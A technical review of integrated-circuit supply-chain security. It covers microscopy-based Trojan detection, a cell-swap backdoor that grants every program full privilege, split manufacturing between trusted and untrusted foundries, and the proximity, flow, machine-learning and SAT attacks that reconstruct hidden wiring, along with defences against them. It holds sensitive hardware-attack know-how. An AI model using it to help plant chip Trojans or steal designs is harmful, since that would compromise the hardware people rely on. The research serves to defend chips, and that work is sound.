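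The level 1 report also has a limited scope. According to Rambus, the report deals mainly with packages containing a single piece of silicon and leaves out the software that runs on the chip. It generally treats confidentiality as a separate security matter. It therefore mostly excludes a foundry selling surplus chips or copying a design. It partly covers a Trojan that leaks an encryption key, because the foundry would have to alter the circuit to create the leak.

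### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct evidence about a chip comes from looking at it. Puschner and colleagues tested this approach on four chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. They split into a red team, which created discrepancies, and a blue team, which had to find them.

After each chip had been made, the red team changed its layout file in ten randomly chosen places, so that the chip and the file no longer matched. This was far cheaper than manufacturing tampered chips, and the blue team's task was the same. In four places, the chip contained a logic cell where the file showed only filler, which occupies gaps between gates and computes nothing. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells.

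The blue team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible. It photographed the layer in small tiles with a scanning electron microscope, joined the tiles into one picture, and aligned it with the layout. Software then cropped the image of each cell. Where the layout showed filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in logic cells. For logic cells, it compared the image with a reference image of the same type of cell and flagged the cell if the two images differed too much.

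| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the design | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
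| Software time (hours) | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The team found all 16 added cells, which were the easier target. This is encouraging for detecting Trojans made of extra circuitry, like the one Perez and Pagliarini built. The three cells it missed on the 28 nm chip were all replacements. That chip also had the most false alarms, 360 against seven real discoveries. A person could still check 367 suspicious cells by eye much faster than 1.5 million.

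Six attempts are too few to give a reliable detection rate. Three finds in six are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88% (95% confidence interval). The red team also chose its locations at random, whereas a real attacker would look for a change that is hard to see.

The 28 nm images took about 36 hours for slightly less than one square millimetre, so at the same speed one microscope would need about five months for a chip of 100 square millimetres. Faster microscopes and several in parallel would shorten this, but newer nodes have finer details, which usually require sharper images. Steffen Becker, a member of the team, said in CASA's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* that microscopes designed for imaging chips already exist, and that working in a clean room would improve detection. Dust and debris accounted for 161 of the wrongly flagged cells.

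The method cannot reveal a change that an attacker made before the owner approved the layout, because the chip and the file would match. The images also show only the lowest layer, so they would not reveal a change confined to the upper wiring.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the published images to find out whether better microscopes would have prevented the misses at 28 nm. They combined up to 50 images of each type of cell to remove dust and noise and get a clean map of its vias. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. Their similarity score is s = m/n, where n is the total number of vias in the two cells and m is the number that line up with a via in the other cell, so a score of 1 means that the two patterns are identical.

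Average scores were between 0.35 and 0.37 at the three older nodes but 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs with a score of 1, the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each, and the 65 nm library had none. At least part of the difference came from the cells themselves, which were more alike at 28 nm, since the researchers had already averaged out most of the image noise. They expect still newer nodes to be worse, though they had data from only one 28 nm library.

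Their backdoor shows how little an attacker would need to change. They replaced two cells in a 28 nm layout of a small processor, and three in a 65 nm version, with lookalikes that had the opposite function and fitted the existing wiring exactly. Either change made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. Their backdoor also has no trigger, so testing whether a program can read protected memory without permission would expose it at once. Adding a trigger would require many more replacements.

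This attack appears to meet the NSA's description of a level 1 threat, since it takes a single point of access and almost no money. Hardware that needs only the lowest level of assurance could therefore face a Trojan that this kind of imaging cannot detect.

Designers can prevent the problem, however, by leaving the confusable cells out of a design. An attacker then has no cell to replace with an identical-looking one, and any replacement will stand out in the images. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software to avoid the nine types of cell in the five identical 28 nm pairs. The resulting processor was only 0.013% larger, its timing was 0.047% worse, and it used 0.022% more power. One analysis of each cell library is enough to learn which cells to avoid. Avoiding them does not protect against changes to dopants, which would need more elaborate and expensive imaging to detect.

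The researchers recommend combining inspection with the older safeguards. They would start with strict control of design files and a record of every change, then exclude cells that are easily mistaken for one another and run electrical tests. Because microscopy costs much more, they would reserve it for designs that need high assurance. Specialists increasingly seem to favour such combinations. After a workshop it held in January 2026, NIST reported growing agreement on an evidence-based approach covering a chip's whole life.

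### How many chips to destroy

This kind of microscopy works only on samples, so how much it reveals about the other chips depends on how the Trojan got in. If someone altered the layout file or the masks before production, every chip made with those masks has the same change, and one well-examined sample could reveal it. A foundry would need a second version of at least one mask to tamper with only part of a batch in this way, which would be difficult for a lone employee to arrange but not for the foundry's management.

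Suppose a foundry has put a Trojan into a fraction f of a large batch, and the buyer examines k chips chosen at random, destroying each in the process. If each examination detects a Trojan with probability d, the chance of missing the tampering is (1 − fd)^k. With a tenth of the chips altered and perfect detection, the buyer must examine 29 chips to bring that chance below 5%. If examination detects only half of the Trojans, as happened with replaced cells at 28 nm, the number rises to 59.

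A company that sells millions of phones could easily spare some chips for destructive testing, but the Pentagon often orders small numbers of custom chips. If it ordered 40 and a dishonest foundry had altered four of them, inspectors would have to destroy 21 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one, even if their test never missed an alteration.

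## How split manufacturing divides a chip between two factories

In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes only the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry adds the upper layers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea to DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020).

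If the first foundry ran extra wafers, the chips would lack their upper wiring, so it could not sell them as working parts. The missing wiring also hinders copying and targeted Trojans, as long as the foundry cannot guess the connections. The foundry could still stop deliveries, however, and the designer now depends on two factories instead of one.

### From one layout to two sets of masks

Designers normally work from a process design kit, the rules and models that a foundry gives its customers. Split manufacturing needs a hybrid kit that combines the first foundry's transistors and lower wiring with the second foundry's upper wiring. Engineers lay out the whole chip with this kit and then cut the file at the split layer, the last metal layer that the first foundry makes. Polla (2011) put the first foundry's share at 15–25 masks and that of the second, trusted foundry at 1–8 in *Trusted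 Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a presentation to prospective US government contractors.

The first foundry stops after the split layer and ships the unfinished wafers. The trusted foundry inspects them, aligns its masks with the existing patterns, and builds the rest of the wiring. Testing and packaging follow, usually at firms the designer also trusts.

The cut has to come directly after a metal layer. In advanced processes a foundry etches the holes for the vias and the trenches for the wires above them, then fills both with metal in one step, so the same foundry must make both. The trusted foundry therefore begins by landing its vias on wires that another company made. Perez and Pagliarini give a basic condition for this to work:

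w ≥ v + 2e

Here w is the minimum width of the first foundry's wires on the split layer, v is the minimum width of the trusted foundry's vias, and e is the margin of metal that the trusted foundry requires on each side of a via. For example, vias that are 100 nm wide and need a margin of 20 nm require wires at least 140 nm wide beneath them. If the first foundry's narrowest wires are only 70 nm, the designer has to widen them wherever a via lands, which takes up space that other wires need. If the two foundries' processes are very different, routing the chip can become impossible. The formula also leaves out more complicated rules in modern processes, such as those about the ends of wires.

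### Choosing the split layer

Wires become wider and further apart towards the top of a chip. The table uses the dimensions of a 45 nm process with ten metal layers. Pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires.

| Split after | Layers withheld from the first foundry | Finest pitch the trusted foundry must make | Ready-made blocks that the split usually cuts through |
|---|---|---|---|
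| M1 | 9 | 140 nm | Standard cells and memories |
| M3 | 7 | 280 nm | Memories |
| M6 | 4 | 800 nm | None |
| M8 | 2 | 1,600 nm | None |

A split after M1 hides almost all the connections between gates. But Polla acknowledged that the first layers of wiring need a plant as capable as the one that made the transistors. A designer with a trusted plant that capable would have much less reason to use an untrusted one. A low split also cuts through blocks that designers normally buy ready-made. Standard cells typically use two metal layers and memories four or five, so engineers would have to redesign these blocks.

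A split after M6 avoids both problems, and an old plant can do the remaining work. However, the first foundry then sees most of the short connections between neighbouring gates, which may help it guess the rest.

Designers can also make the lower half less informative. Polla considered gate arrays, regular grids of transistors that get their function from the wiring above. A foundry making one would learn nothing about the intended circuit, and the regular pattern would be easier to inspect for Trojans. However, the design would be significantly worse, because engineers could no longer fit the transistors to the circuit.

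### Working on another company's wafers

A working group of US defence contractors, chip companies and officials counted mask alignment and compatible materials among the unsolved problems in *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), published by the National Defense Industrial Association. To align their masks, the foundries generally have to share details of their processes, which they guard closely. The second foundry's materials must also stick to the first foundry's and withstand the stresses of heating. By contrast, Knechtel and colleagues describe preparing and shipping the unfinished wafers as the only difference for the supply chain.

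In *New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication*, the group's chairman, Hays (2017), described each pairing of foundries as effectively a new process node. Customers expect a node to come with tested design software, cell libraries and memories, which somebody would have to develop and test again for every pairing. For comparison, NDIA cites an industry executive's estimate that companies spend about $500 million a year developing circuit blocks for TSMC's processes.

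Yield, the share of chips that work, depends on both factories. If 90% of chips survive the first factory's steps and 95% of those survive the second's, about 86% work at the end. A failed chip does not by itself show which factory was at fault, so the first could blame shipping or poor alignment while the second blames the wafers it received. If the second factory ruins a good wafer, the customer loses the first factory's work too, which is the more expensive half.

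The customer and the two foundries would need a contract that settles who pays in each case, and a way to determine the condition of the wafers when they changed hands. In *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs*, Nenni (2019) lists dimensional and electrical inspection on arrival among the technical challenges, which he considers daunting but solvable.

Testing the lower half alone is difficult because most of its gates are not yet connected. Engineers can measure separate test transistors on the wafer, which would reveal a badly run process but might miss deliberate damage elsewhere. Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi (2014), in *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack*, proposed building a set of upper wiring solely for testing, to catch a foundry that had made its half wear out early. The trusted foundry can check its own wiring for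 breaks and short circuits on wafers without transistors, but this doesn't show whether the wiring will connect properly to the other foundry's gates.

### The IARPA programme and its test chips

Most of the working split-manufactured chips came from the Trusted Integrated Chips programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA briefed prospective contractors in July 2011 and called for proposals that October. It wanted the performance of the best commercial foundries with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry.

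Polla, who ran the programme, expected that any malicious circuit would either be detected or have no power. Expecting it to have no power seems optimistic, because standard cells in a row usually share power lines in the lowest metal layer. A Trojan built from ordinary cells could draw power from those lines.

The plan was to go from 130 nm to 22 nm in four years according to Polla's presentation, or five according to IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) Program Broad Agency Announcement* (2011). Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the two halves of production, and the University of Southern California's MOSIS service put several designs on each wafer to share the cost. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips* page lists seven main contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, the University of Southern California, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon Vision Systems and LGS Innovations.

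For the first chips, GlobalFoundries made the transistors and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, made the wiring, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013). Six teams then added their own layers, such as an image sensor from Raytheon and a new type of memory from Stanford, so the programme was also a way to combine ordinary transistors with unusual materials. GlobalFoundries later took over IBM's plant, which meant that one company owned the factories on both sides of the original split.

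In 2013 Hill and colleagues reported a working FPGA with 1.3 million transistors, made in two foundries. It was asynchronous, meaning its parts signalled to one another when they finished a step instead of following a common clock. In 2014 Vaidyanathan's team at Carnegie Mellon reported 130 nm test chips split after M1, the most demanding place to cut. According to the abstract, which Nenni reproduces, the split had a negligible effect on performance and area compared with making the whole chip offshore. Perez and Pagliarini's summary of the published demonstrations gives a fault rate of about 0% and a performance loss of about 5%.

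These results show that two factories can build a working chip together. They are less informative about whether an old plant can finish wafers from a much newer one, which is the case that matters commercially. Burlington had finer equipment than a 130 nm chip needed. An asynchronous circuit is also an easier test, because slower wires delay its signals without necessarily causing errors. A near-zero fault rate on research chips is weak evidence about yield in mass production.

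By March 2016 the programme's contractors had moved from 130 nm through 65 nm to 28 nm, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). Samsung split one 28 nm process between its plants in Austin, Texas, and South Korea. Keeping both halves within one company avoids sharing secrets with a competitor, but that company could also put the two halves of the design together. IARPA planned to combine 28 nm transistors with 45 nm wiring in the last phase, which would have been a more realistic test of older equipment, though the gap was still only about two generations.

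### Stacked chips and interposers

If a foundry will not sell half-finished wafers, a designer can instead divide the circuit into two complete chips, have an untrusted foundry make one and a trusted foundry make the other, and then join them. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) recommends putting the parts that control the system on the trusted chip and the parts that do heavy computation on the untrusted one. In a military radio, the trusted chip might hold the encryption key while the untrusted one processes the signal.

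The NDIA group was much more positive about this approach than about splitting a single chip, and expected it to have merit in many projects. It warned that the division raises development costs, may slow the system down and exposes the connections between the chips. The untrusted chip could also contain a Trojan. Hays suggested encrypting the traffic between the chips and having trusted circuitry monitor the untrusted one.

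Stacking the chips shortens the connections between them. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* that it also lets a designer spread the circuit over more than two foundries. In one design they describe, a security chip sits on top of a processor and monitors or encrypts its critical signals. The processor works without the security chip, so a manufacturer could add it only for customers who need it. In *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) instead place two untrusted chips face to face and disguise the vertical connections between them with wiring from a trusted source.

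An interposer is a base layer that carries the wiring between several small chips, or chiplets, in one package. A trusted factory can make a passive interposer, which contains only wires, with fairly old equipment. An active interposer also contains transistors, so the designer can move part of the circuit out of the untrusted chiplets. But transistors give defects more ways to ruin the interposer. Gu and colleagues reproduce calculated yields for different defect densities:

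| Share of the interposer with transistors | Yield at 500 defects per m² | Yield at 2,000 defects per m² |
|---|---|---|
| None (passive) | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| All | 87.2% | 61.5% |

A designer can thus move a small part of the circuit into the interposer with little loss of yield, but would lose nearly two in five fully active interposers at the higher defect density. The paper giving these figures appeared online in 2025, but its text seems to date from about 2016.

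Chip companies already use interposers in commercial products to improve performance, so assembly is less of an obstacle than finishing another foundry's wafer. But the security is different because each foundry sees a complete block and lacks only its connections to the others. A foundry that makes a whole encryption chiplet can study the encryption circuit and put a Trojan inside it.

Recent work has added little evidence about whether split manufacturing is practical. *TetrisLock* (2025), which applies splitting to quantum circuits, calls split manufacturing of ordinary chips feasible but relies on earlier demonstrations. It also repeats the suggestion of a trusted control layer and an untrusted computation layer.

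### Why it has not reached production

There appears to be no public record of a production chip whose transistors were made at an untrusted foundry and whose wiring was added at a separate, trusted one. A classified programme could have used the method without announcing it. Some companies have offered related services. Tezzaron's *Can You Trust Your Chips* advertised stacked chips that used layers from untrusted factories and were finished at Novati's trusted plant in Austin, but it does not show that any were sold.

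The Pentagon received repeated advice to build the capability. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Ensuring Access to Trusted State-of-the-Art Microelectronics* (2016), a study the Pentagon commissioned in 2015 included split manufacturing among six recommendations, but only for somewhat older technologies. For chips at 45 nm and below, it favoured trusted masks and other safeguards. In 2018 the institute recommended split manufacturing for advanced chips too, with a government-owned plant to add the wiring, which suggests that the Pentagon still had no such plant. Two years later, Perez and Pagliarini wrote that the method was not part of the chip supply chain.

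The Potomac Institute argued that a government wiring plant could work with any foundry that made transistors, ending the dependence on a single supplier. The NDIA group's findings suggest otherwise, since every new pairing would need its own development and testing. NDIA has the stronger case, because a new foundry would bring different wire widths, materials and alignment requirements, and the government could change suppliers only after investing again.

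The group saw no near-term prospect of using an untrusted foundry for the transistors. It was more hopeful about splitting production between two trusted foundries, for example by putting Novati's copper wiring on silicon-germanium transistors from Jazz, another accredited firm. That could give military customers new combinations of materials, but it would not give them access to the newest nodes.

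Foundries also have little to gain. A leading foundry would have to disclose sensitive details of its process and sell a product outside its normal business, probably in small quantities. The Potomac Institute cited an estimate that the Trusted Foundry contract brought in less than 2% of GlobalFoundries' annual revenue. Military orders for split chips would probably be an even smaller share of revenue at a larger foundry such as TSMC.

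## Guessing the hidden wires, and making them harder to guess

Split manufacturing protects a design only as long as the first foundry cannot work out the missing wiring. Suppose a split cuts ten wires, leaving ten gate outputs and ten gate inputs unconnected. If each output feeds exactly one input, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair them. A random pairing would get one wire right on average, however many wires the split cuts.

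An attacker can do much better, because layout software puts connected gates close together to keep wires short, which makes the chip faster and saves power. Joining each loose input to the nearest loose output will therefore restore many of the missing wires.

### Joining the nearest ends

Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri published the first attack of this kind in 2013, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, and called it the proximity attack. Their attacker works at the first foundry and has converted the lower layers into an incomplete netlist. The attacker takes one unconnected input, lists the outputs that could feed it, connects it to the closest one, and then does the same for the next input.

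Three rules shorten the list. An input can connect only to an output or to one of the chip's external contacts. A wire normally enters a block of gates once and branches inside it, so each loose output connects to a single input. Without this rule, each of the ten outputs could feed any combination of the ten inputs, which would give 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities instead of 3.6 million. Finally, ordinary logic almost never feeds a gate's output back to its own input, so the attacker can reject any connection that would create a loop.

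The researchers tested the attack on nine circuits from ISCAS-85, a set of small circuits originally used to compare chip-testing software. They divided each circuit into two blocks and hid the wires that ran between the blocks or to the external contacts. In the smallest circuit, one loose input lay 1 unit from its true partner and 1.41 units from a wrong one. The attack restored every hidden connection in that circuit and 96% on average across the nine.

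### Three ways to score a guess

The correct connection rate is the share of hidden connections that an attack restores. It does not show whether the reconstructed circuit works, so researchers also feed the same random inputs to the original and the reconstruction and measure the share of output bits that differ. A difference of 0% means the attacker has succeeded. The defender wants 50%, because at 100% every bit is inverted, which is easy to undo. Some studies instead report an error rate, the share of inputs for which at least one output bit is wrong.

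These measures can diverge widely. Rajendran and colleagues tried to defend against their own attack by swapping pins at the edges of the blocks, choosing the swaps that would corrupt the most outputs. The attack still recovered 87% of the connections, but the average difference in output bits rose from about 10% to 42%. In one circuit, c3540, half of the output bits were wrong even though the attack recovered 85% of the connections.

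A third measure suits attacks that produce a list of possible partners for each loose end instead of a single answer. Researchers report how long the lists are and how often they contain the true partner. A short list leaves less work for other methods, such as checking each candidate for loops.

### Solving for all the wires together

The rules about blocks are less useful on many modern designs, because engineers often have the software place all the gates together. Such a "flattened" design has no block boundaries to exploit. In *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the nearest-end attack restored only 24% of the connections in flattened designs.

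Their own attack considers all the loose ends at once. Joining nearest ends one by one can use up an output that another input needed more. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the missing wires as a network of pipes. Each loose output can supply a limited electrical load, each loose input draws a known amount, and sending load from output i to input j costs wᵢⱼ per unit, the distance between them. If xᵢⱼ is the load sent, the attacker looks for the flow that minimises

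Σ wᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

while supplying every input and overloading no output. The attacker first removes pipes that would make a signal arrive too late, or that run against the direction in which the stubs of cut wire point. If the answer contains a loop, the attacker deletes the longest guessed connection and solves the problem again.

This attack restored 68% of the connections on average in circuits from ISCAS-85 and a newer set, ITC-99, and all of them in two circuits. The error rate was just under 50%, down from around 90% with the nearest-end attack. Results were much weaker on the largest circuit, b18, which has about 94,000 gates. Perez and Pagliarini give a correct connection rate of 17% for it, compared with less than 1% for the older attack. Wang and colleagues also found that their attack did worse as they hid more layers.

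### Learning from finished layouts

A foundry that makes ordinary chips receives complete layouts from its customers, so it has plenty of examples in which all the connections are known. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on the complete layouts of nine designs and checked it on five others before using it to attack 16 more.

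For each loose input, the attack first picks 31 possible partners by distance and direction. The network receives figures for each pair, such as distance, electrical load and the length of visible wire, along with images of the surrounding wiring at three scales. It scores each pair, and the attacker accepts the one with the highest score. If the true partner is not among the 31, the guess will be wrong.

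| Circuit | Loose inputs, split after M1 | Connections restored | Loose inputs, split after M3 | Connections restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 231 | 8% | 43 | 86% |
| c7552 | 2,008 | 11% | 296 | 72% |
| b14 | 6,338 | 9% | 2,117 | 30% |
| b18 | 84,292 | 5% | 32,719 | 24% |

On average the network restored 11% of the connections after an M1 split and 66% after an M3 split, compared with 9% and 59% for the flow attack. The larger gain was in speed. At M3, the network took seven seconds on average and the flow attack took 49 minutes.

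Those averages overstate how well both attacks work on large circuits. They leave out the circuits on which the flow attack had not finished after 100,000 seconds, which at M3 were the two largest. They also give c432, with 43 loose inputs, the same weight as circuits with thousands. Weighting all 16 circuits by their number of loose inputs lowers the network's success rate to roughly 25% at M3 and 5% at M1.

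### Designs with a million gates

Attacks have had their weakest results on the superblue designs, which industry released for a 2011 contest in placing gates. The largest have up to two million nets (sets of points joined by wiring), spread over nine metal layers. *Are proximity attacks a threat to the security of split manufacturing* (2016), by Magaña, Shi and Davoodi, found that joining the nearest wire ends on these designs seldom got more than 5% of the connections right.

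*Analysis of the Security of Split Manufacturing of Integrated Circuits* (Magaña, 2018) therefore concentrates on candidate lists. The most successful version of the attack draws a search area around each loose end and enlarges it where the wiring is congested. The table gives results for superblue1, counting only nets that the split cuts at exactly two points. The nearest-end figures are the best that any version achieved.

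| Split after | Loose ends | Nearest-end guesses that were right | Average length of candidate list | Lists containing the true partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 638,236 | 5.5% | 516 | 82% |
| M4 | 168,602 | 1.5% | 725 | 65% |
| M6 | 47,112 | 0.8% | 562 | 54% |
| M8 | 7,542 | 1.9% | 183 | 43% |

A 5.5% success rate is poor for anyone who wants a working copy of the chip, but it amounts to almost 35,000 correctly matched ends, whereas random pairing would have produced about one. The lists also rule out more than 99.9% of the possible partners after an M2 split.

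Machine learning shortened the lists most for splits near the top of the chip. For a split after M8, Magaña reports cutting the lists to about 8% of their previous length, with the true partner still included 99.9% of the time. A trusted foundry with old equipment could take over most easily at M8, so the most convenient split may also be the least secure. For splits at lower layers, the same approach identified the exact partner for only about 2–3% of loose ends in superblue1, according to Perez and Pagliarini's comparison.

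### Why the results disagree

Perez and Pagliarini attribute much of the gap to circuit size. The circuits in the 2013 study averaged about 1,300 gates, while the superblue designs averaged 951,000. A larger circuit has more loose ends, so each has more possible wrong partners. They also note that studies used different circuits and measures, and that several did not specify the split layer, which makes direct comparison difficult or impossible.

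Size does not explain everything. On c7552, the nearest-end attack restored 94% of the connections in the 2013 study but only 42% when Wang and colleagues tried it on a flattened version. The 2013 study hid only wires that ran between two blocks or to the outside. Magaña calls this unrealistic because a real split cuts every wire that rises above the chosen layer, which seems right.

Magaña's attacks did not use electrical load, timing or the direction of cut wires, all of which a foundry could use. The low match rates on superblue1 therefore come from fairly simple attacks, and a determined foundry might achieve higher ones.

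The dissertation describes Magaña's attacker as having only the lower layers. Perez and Pagliarini write that this attacker already has the full netlist, which would make the weak results even more surprising, but the difference in knowledge they mention probably doesn't exist.

The evidence suggests that a simple split gives a small circuit little protection if the cut is at M3 or above. Nobody appears to have publicly reconstructed a million-gate commercial layout from its lower layers alone, but this is only moderately reassuring because most published attempts date from 2013 to 2019. The newest published attack seems to be UN-SPLIT, from 2023, which uses a graph neural network to predict missing links. None seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the published success rates may well understate what is possible now.

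### When the attacker can buy a finished chip

All of these attacks assume that the foundry has no working copy of the chip. Chen and Vemuri developed an attack for a foundry that has one. They replaced the missing wiring with switches that could join any loose output to any loose input. They then used a SAT solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true, to find switch settings that reproduced the working chip's behaviour. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the attack recovered a netlist with the correct function for every circuit tested, including b18. For seven of the circuits, the connections were identical to the originals.

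Perez and Pagliarini consider this attack much less widely applicable, because chips for military or space use are not for sale. That objection is weaker for commercial products. A foundry that made the lower half of a phone chip could buy the phone, then use what it learned in later production runs. It could also remove the finished chip's layers one by one and photograph the hidden wiring. For a chip on open sale, a split mainly protects the batches the foundry makes before it can obtain one.

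### Moving gates and rerouting wires

Designers can make guessing harder by removing the clues that layout software leaves. The method with the least overhead is to move selected gates a short distance. Wang and colleagues choose gates whose neighbours usually carry the opposite signal, so that a wrong guess causes the most errors, and let the wires lengthen by up to about 10%. Their best version lengthened the wires by 3.2% on average and raised the error rate from under 50% to over 80%.

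It hardly changed the share of correct connections, though. In Perez and Pagliarini's comparison, that share fell from 58% to 52% in c432 and rose from 15% to 16% in b18. A foundry trying to copy the whole chip would be worse off, but one that needed only a few wires for a Trojan would lose little.

Another method leaves the gates in place and sends wires on detours, or adds decoy wires near a loose end so that the nearest possible match is the wrong one. For c432, this reduced the correct connection rate from 92% to 79%.

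Sengupta and colleagues, in 2017, tried to measure the clue itself. Let X be the distance between two gates and D record whether they are connected. The information that one gives about the other is

I(X;D) = H(X) − H(X|D)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the distance and H(X|D) is the uncertainty that remains once D is known. If the result is zero, distance gives no clue about which gates are connected. Placing gates at random comes close to this but makes many wires very long. As a compromise, the researchers colour the gates so that no two connected gates have the same colour, then place each colour in its own area. Neighbouring gates are then usually unconnected. With c7552 split after M1, the correct connection rate fell from 13% to 2%.

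Sources disagree on how much this scheme increases area, power and delay. Perez and Pagliarini put each increase below 10%, whereas Magaña lists 60%, 50% and 18% respectively. They may be describing different variants or circuits, so the lower figures are not a safe basis for planning.

*Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) describes a more thorough deception. The designer swaps the destinations of randomly chosen wires before layout, so the software optimises the wrong circuit. The distances, wire directions and electrical loads in the lower layers then suggest false connections, and the hidden layers restore the true ones. In Perez and Pagliarini's comparison, the method reduced the correct connection rate for c7552 from 94% to zero.

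### Lifting wires above the split

Attackers can read any wire in the lower layers, so a designer may move more wires up into the hidden layers, a technique called wire lifting. This hides more connections without lowering the split, which would require a more advanced trusted plant.

Magaña's version works with ordinary design software. It marks unused space on the split layer as blocked, so the software has to route some wires on higher layers. With a split after M4, the average candidate list across five superblue designs grew from 993 to 1,254 entries. The chips did not get larger, but a list a quarter longer is only a modest obstacle to an attacker.

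Perez and Pagliarini describe concerted lifting, a scheme by Patnaik and colleagues that chooses the wires more carefully. It lifts those that feed many gates, because one wrong guess then causes errors in many places. It also controls the distance between loose ends and gives short wires a false second end. The correct connection rate for c7552 fell from 98% to zero. Patnaik and colleagues tested the attack only on small circuits, and for the superblue designs they reported only the overheads.

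A score of zero also applies only to the attack that produced it. An attacker who knew about the defence could train a neural network on layouts that use it. Li and colleagues left that experiment for future work.

### Hiding a gate among k lookalikes

In 2013 Imeson, Emtenan, Garg and Tripunitara proposed a measure of security that does not depend on a particular attack. In a later book chapter on the measure, Garg and Rajendran distinguish a weak attacker, who wants to steal the design, from a strong one, who already has the complete netlist, perhaps from an accomplice at the design firm, and wants to alter the chip. The measure assumes the strong attacker. This attacker knows, for example, which gate in the netlist controls access to a radio's encryption key, but still has to find that gate among the thousands on the wafer.

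The attacker tries to match the gates in the netlist with those on the wafer. A match is valid if each gate is paired with one of the same type and every visible wire corresponds to a wire in the netlist. A gate is k-secure if the valid matches together place it at k or more different positions on the wafer. A design is k-secure if every gate the designer wants to protect is k-secure.

A circuit might have four AND gates, only one of which feeds an inverter. If the designer lifts all the wires, any of the four gates on the wafer could be the one the attacker wants, so k = 4. If the wire to the inverter stays visible, the attacker can identify that gate, so k = 1.

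If an attacker must choose among m possible positions, where m is at least k, and has no reason to prefer any of them, a single guess is correct with probability 1/m, which is at most 1/k. For k = 48, that limit is about 2%.

The condition that the attacker has no preference matters because k-security counts the possible positions but does not guarantee that they are equally likely. If the distances between gates made one position 60% likely, the attacker's best guess would succeed 60% of the time even with k = 48. Perez and Pagliarini note that the researchers did not test their layouts with a proximity attack. A designer can reduce this risk by leaving the lifted wires out of the placement software's input, but the wires will then be longer.

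The attacker could also alter several candidates. Changing j of k equally likely gates hits the target with probability j/k, so changing all k is certain to hit it. But more changes need more room and are more likely to be noticed by inspectors. If inspection had a 2% chance of catching each change independently, a single Trojan would go undetected 98% of the time, while a set of 48 would go entirely undetected only about 38% of the time.

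The changes may not be independent, though. If all 48 Trojans had the same rare trigger, a functional test that missed the trigger would miss all of them. The attacker's remaining problem is that 47 wrong gates would malfunction along with the right one. The protection is therefore greatest against attacks that need precision. The extra malfunctions would probably spoil an attempt to leak the radio's key unnoticed, but they could be acceptable to someone who wants to shut the radio down.

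It also adds a lot of wire. For c432, Perez and Pagliarini report that raising k from 1 to 48 required lifting every wire and increased total wire length by 477%. A later scheme added dummy gates and wires and protected only the gates most likely to be targeted by a Trojan. It reached k = 15 with 18% more area and 180% more wire, and k = 25 with 58% more area and 295% more wire. Even these increases would be hard to accept across a whole commercial chip, but a designer might accept them for one small block.

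### Putting a key in the hidden wiring

In 2019, Sengupta and colleagues suggested a different use of the upper layers. The designer adds extra gates to the circuit, each with an additional input that must receive a fixed 0 or 1 for the chip to work correctly. Together these values form a secret key. Small cells elsewhere on the chip supply them, and the wires from those cells to the extra gates run only through the hidden layers.

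The first foundry receives the extra gates and the cells that supply the values, but not the wires between them. The designer places the supply cells at random, so an extra gate's nearest supply cell is no more likely than any other to be the right one. If the layout gives no other clue, an attacker guessing a key of n bits succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in 18 billion billion for a 64-bit key.

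This borrows from logic locking, but the trusted foundry builds the key into the wiring, so nobody has to load it after production or store it in memory. Every chip of that design therefore has the same key, and anyone who photographs the upper layers of a finished chip can read it. The key also protects only the functions that depend on it, so an attacker might still guess the ordinary hidden wires elsewhere in the circuit and put a Trojan there.

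Each key bit adds one gate, one supply cell and one long wire. For a key of fixed length, this overhead is large in a circuit of a few hundred gates, but becomes relatively small as the circuit grows.

### What the defences cost

The table combines results and overheads from Magaña, Wang and colleagues, and Perez and Pagliarini. The overheads are increases over an unprotected layout, mostly averaged over several circuits. A dash means these sources give no figure. The tests used different attacks and split layers, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

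| Defence | Correct connections, before and after | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small moves of gates | 58% to 52% (c432) | – | 0.27% | 0.26% |
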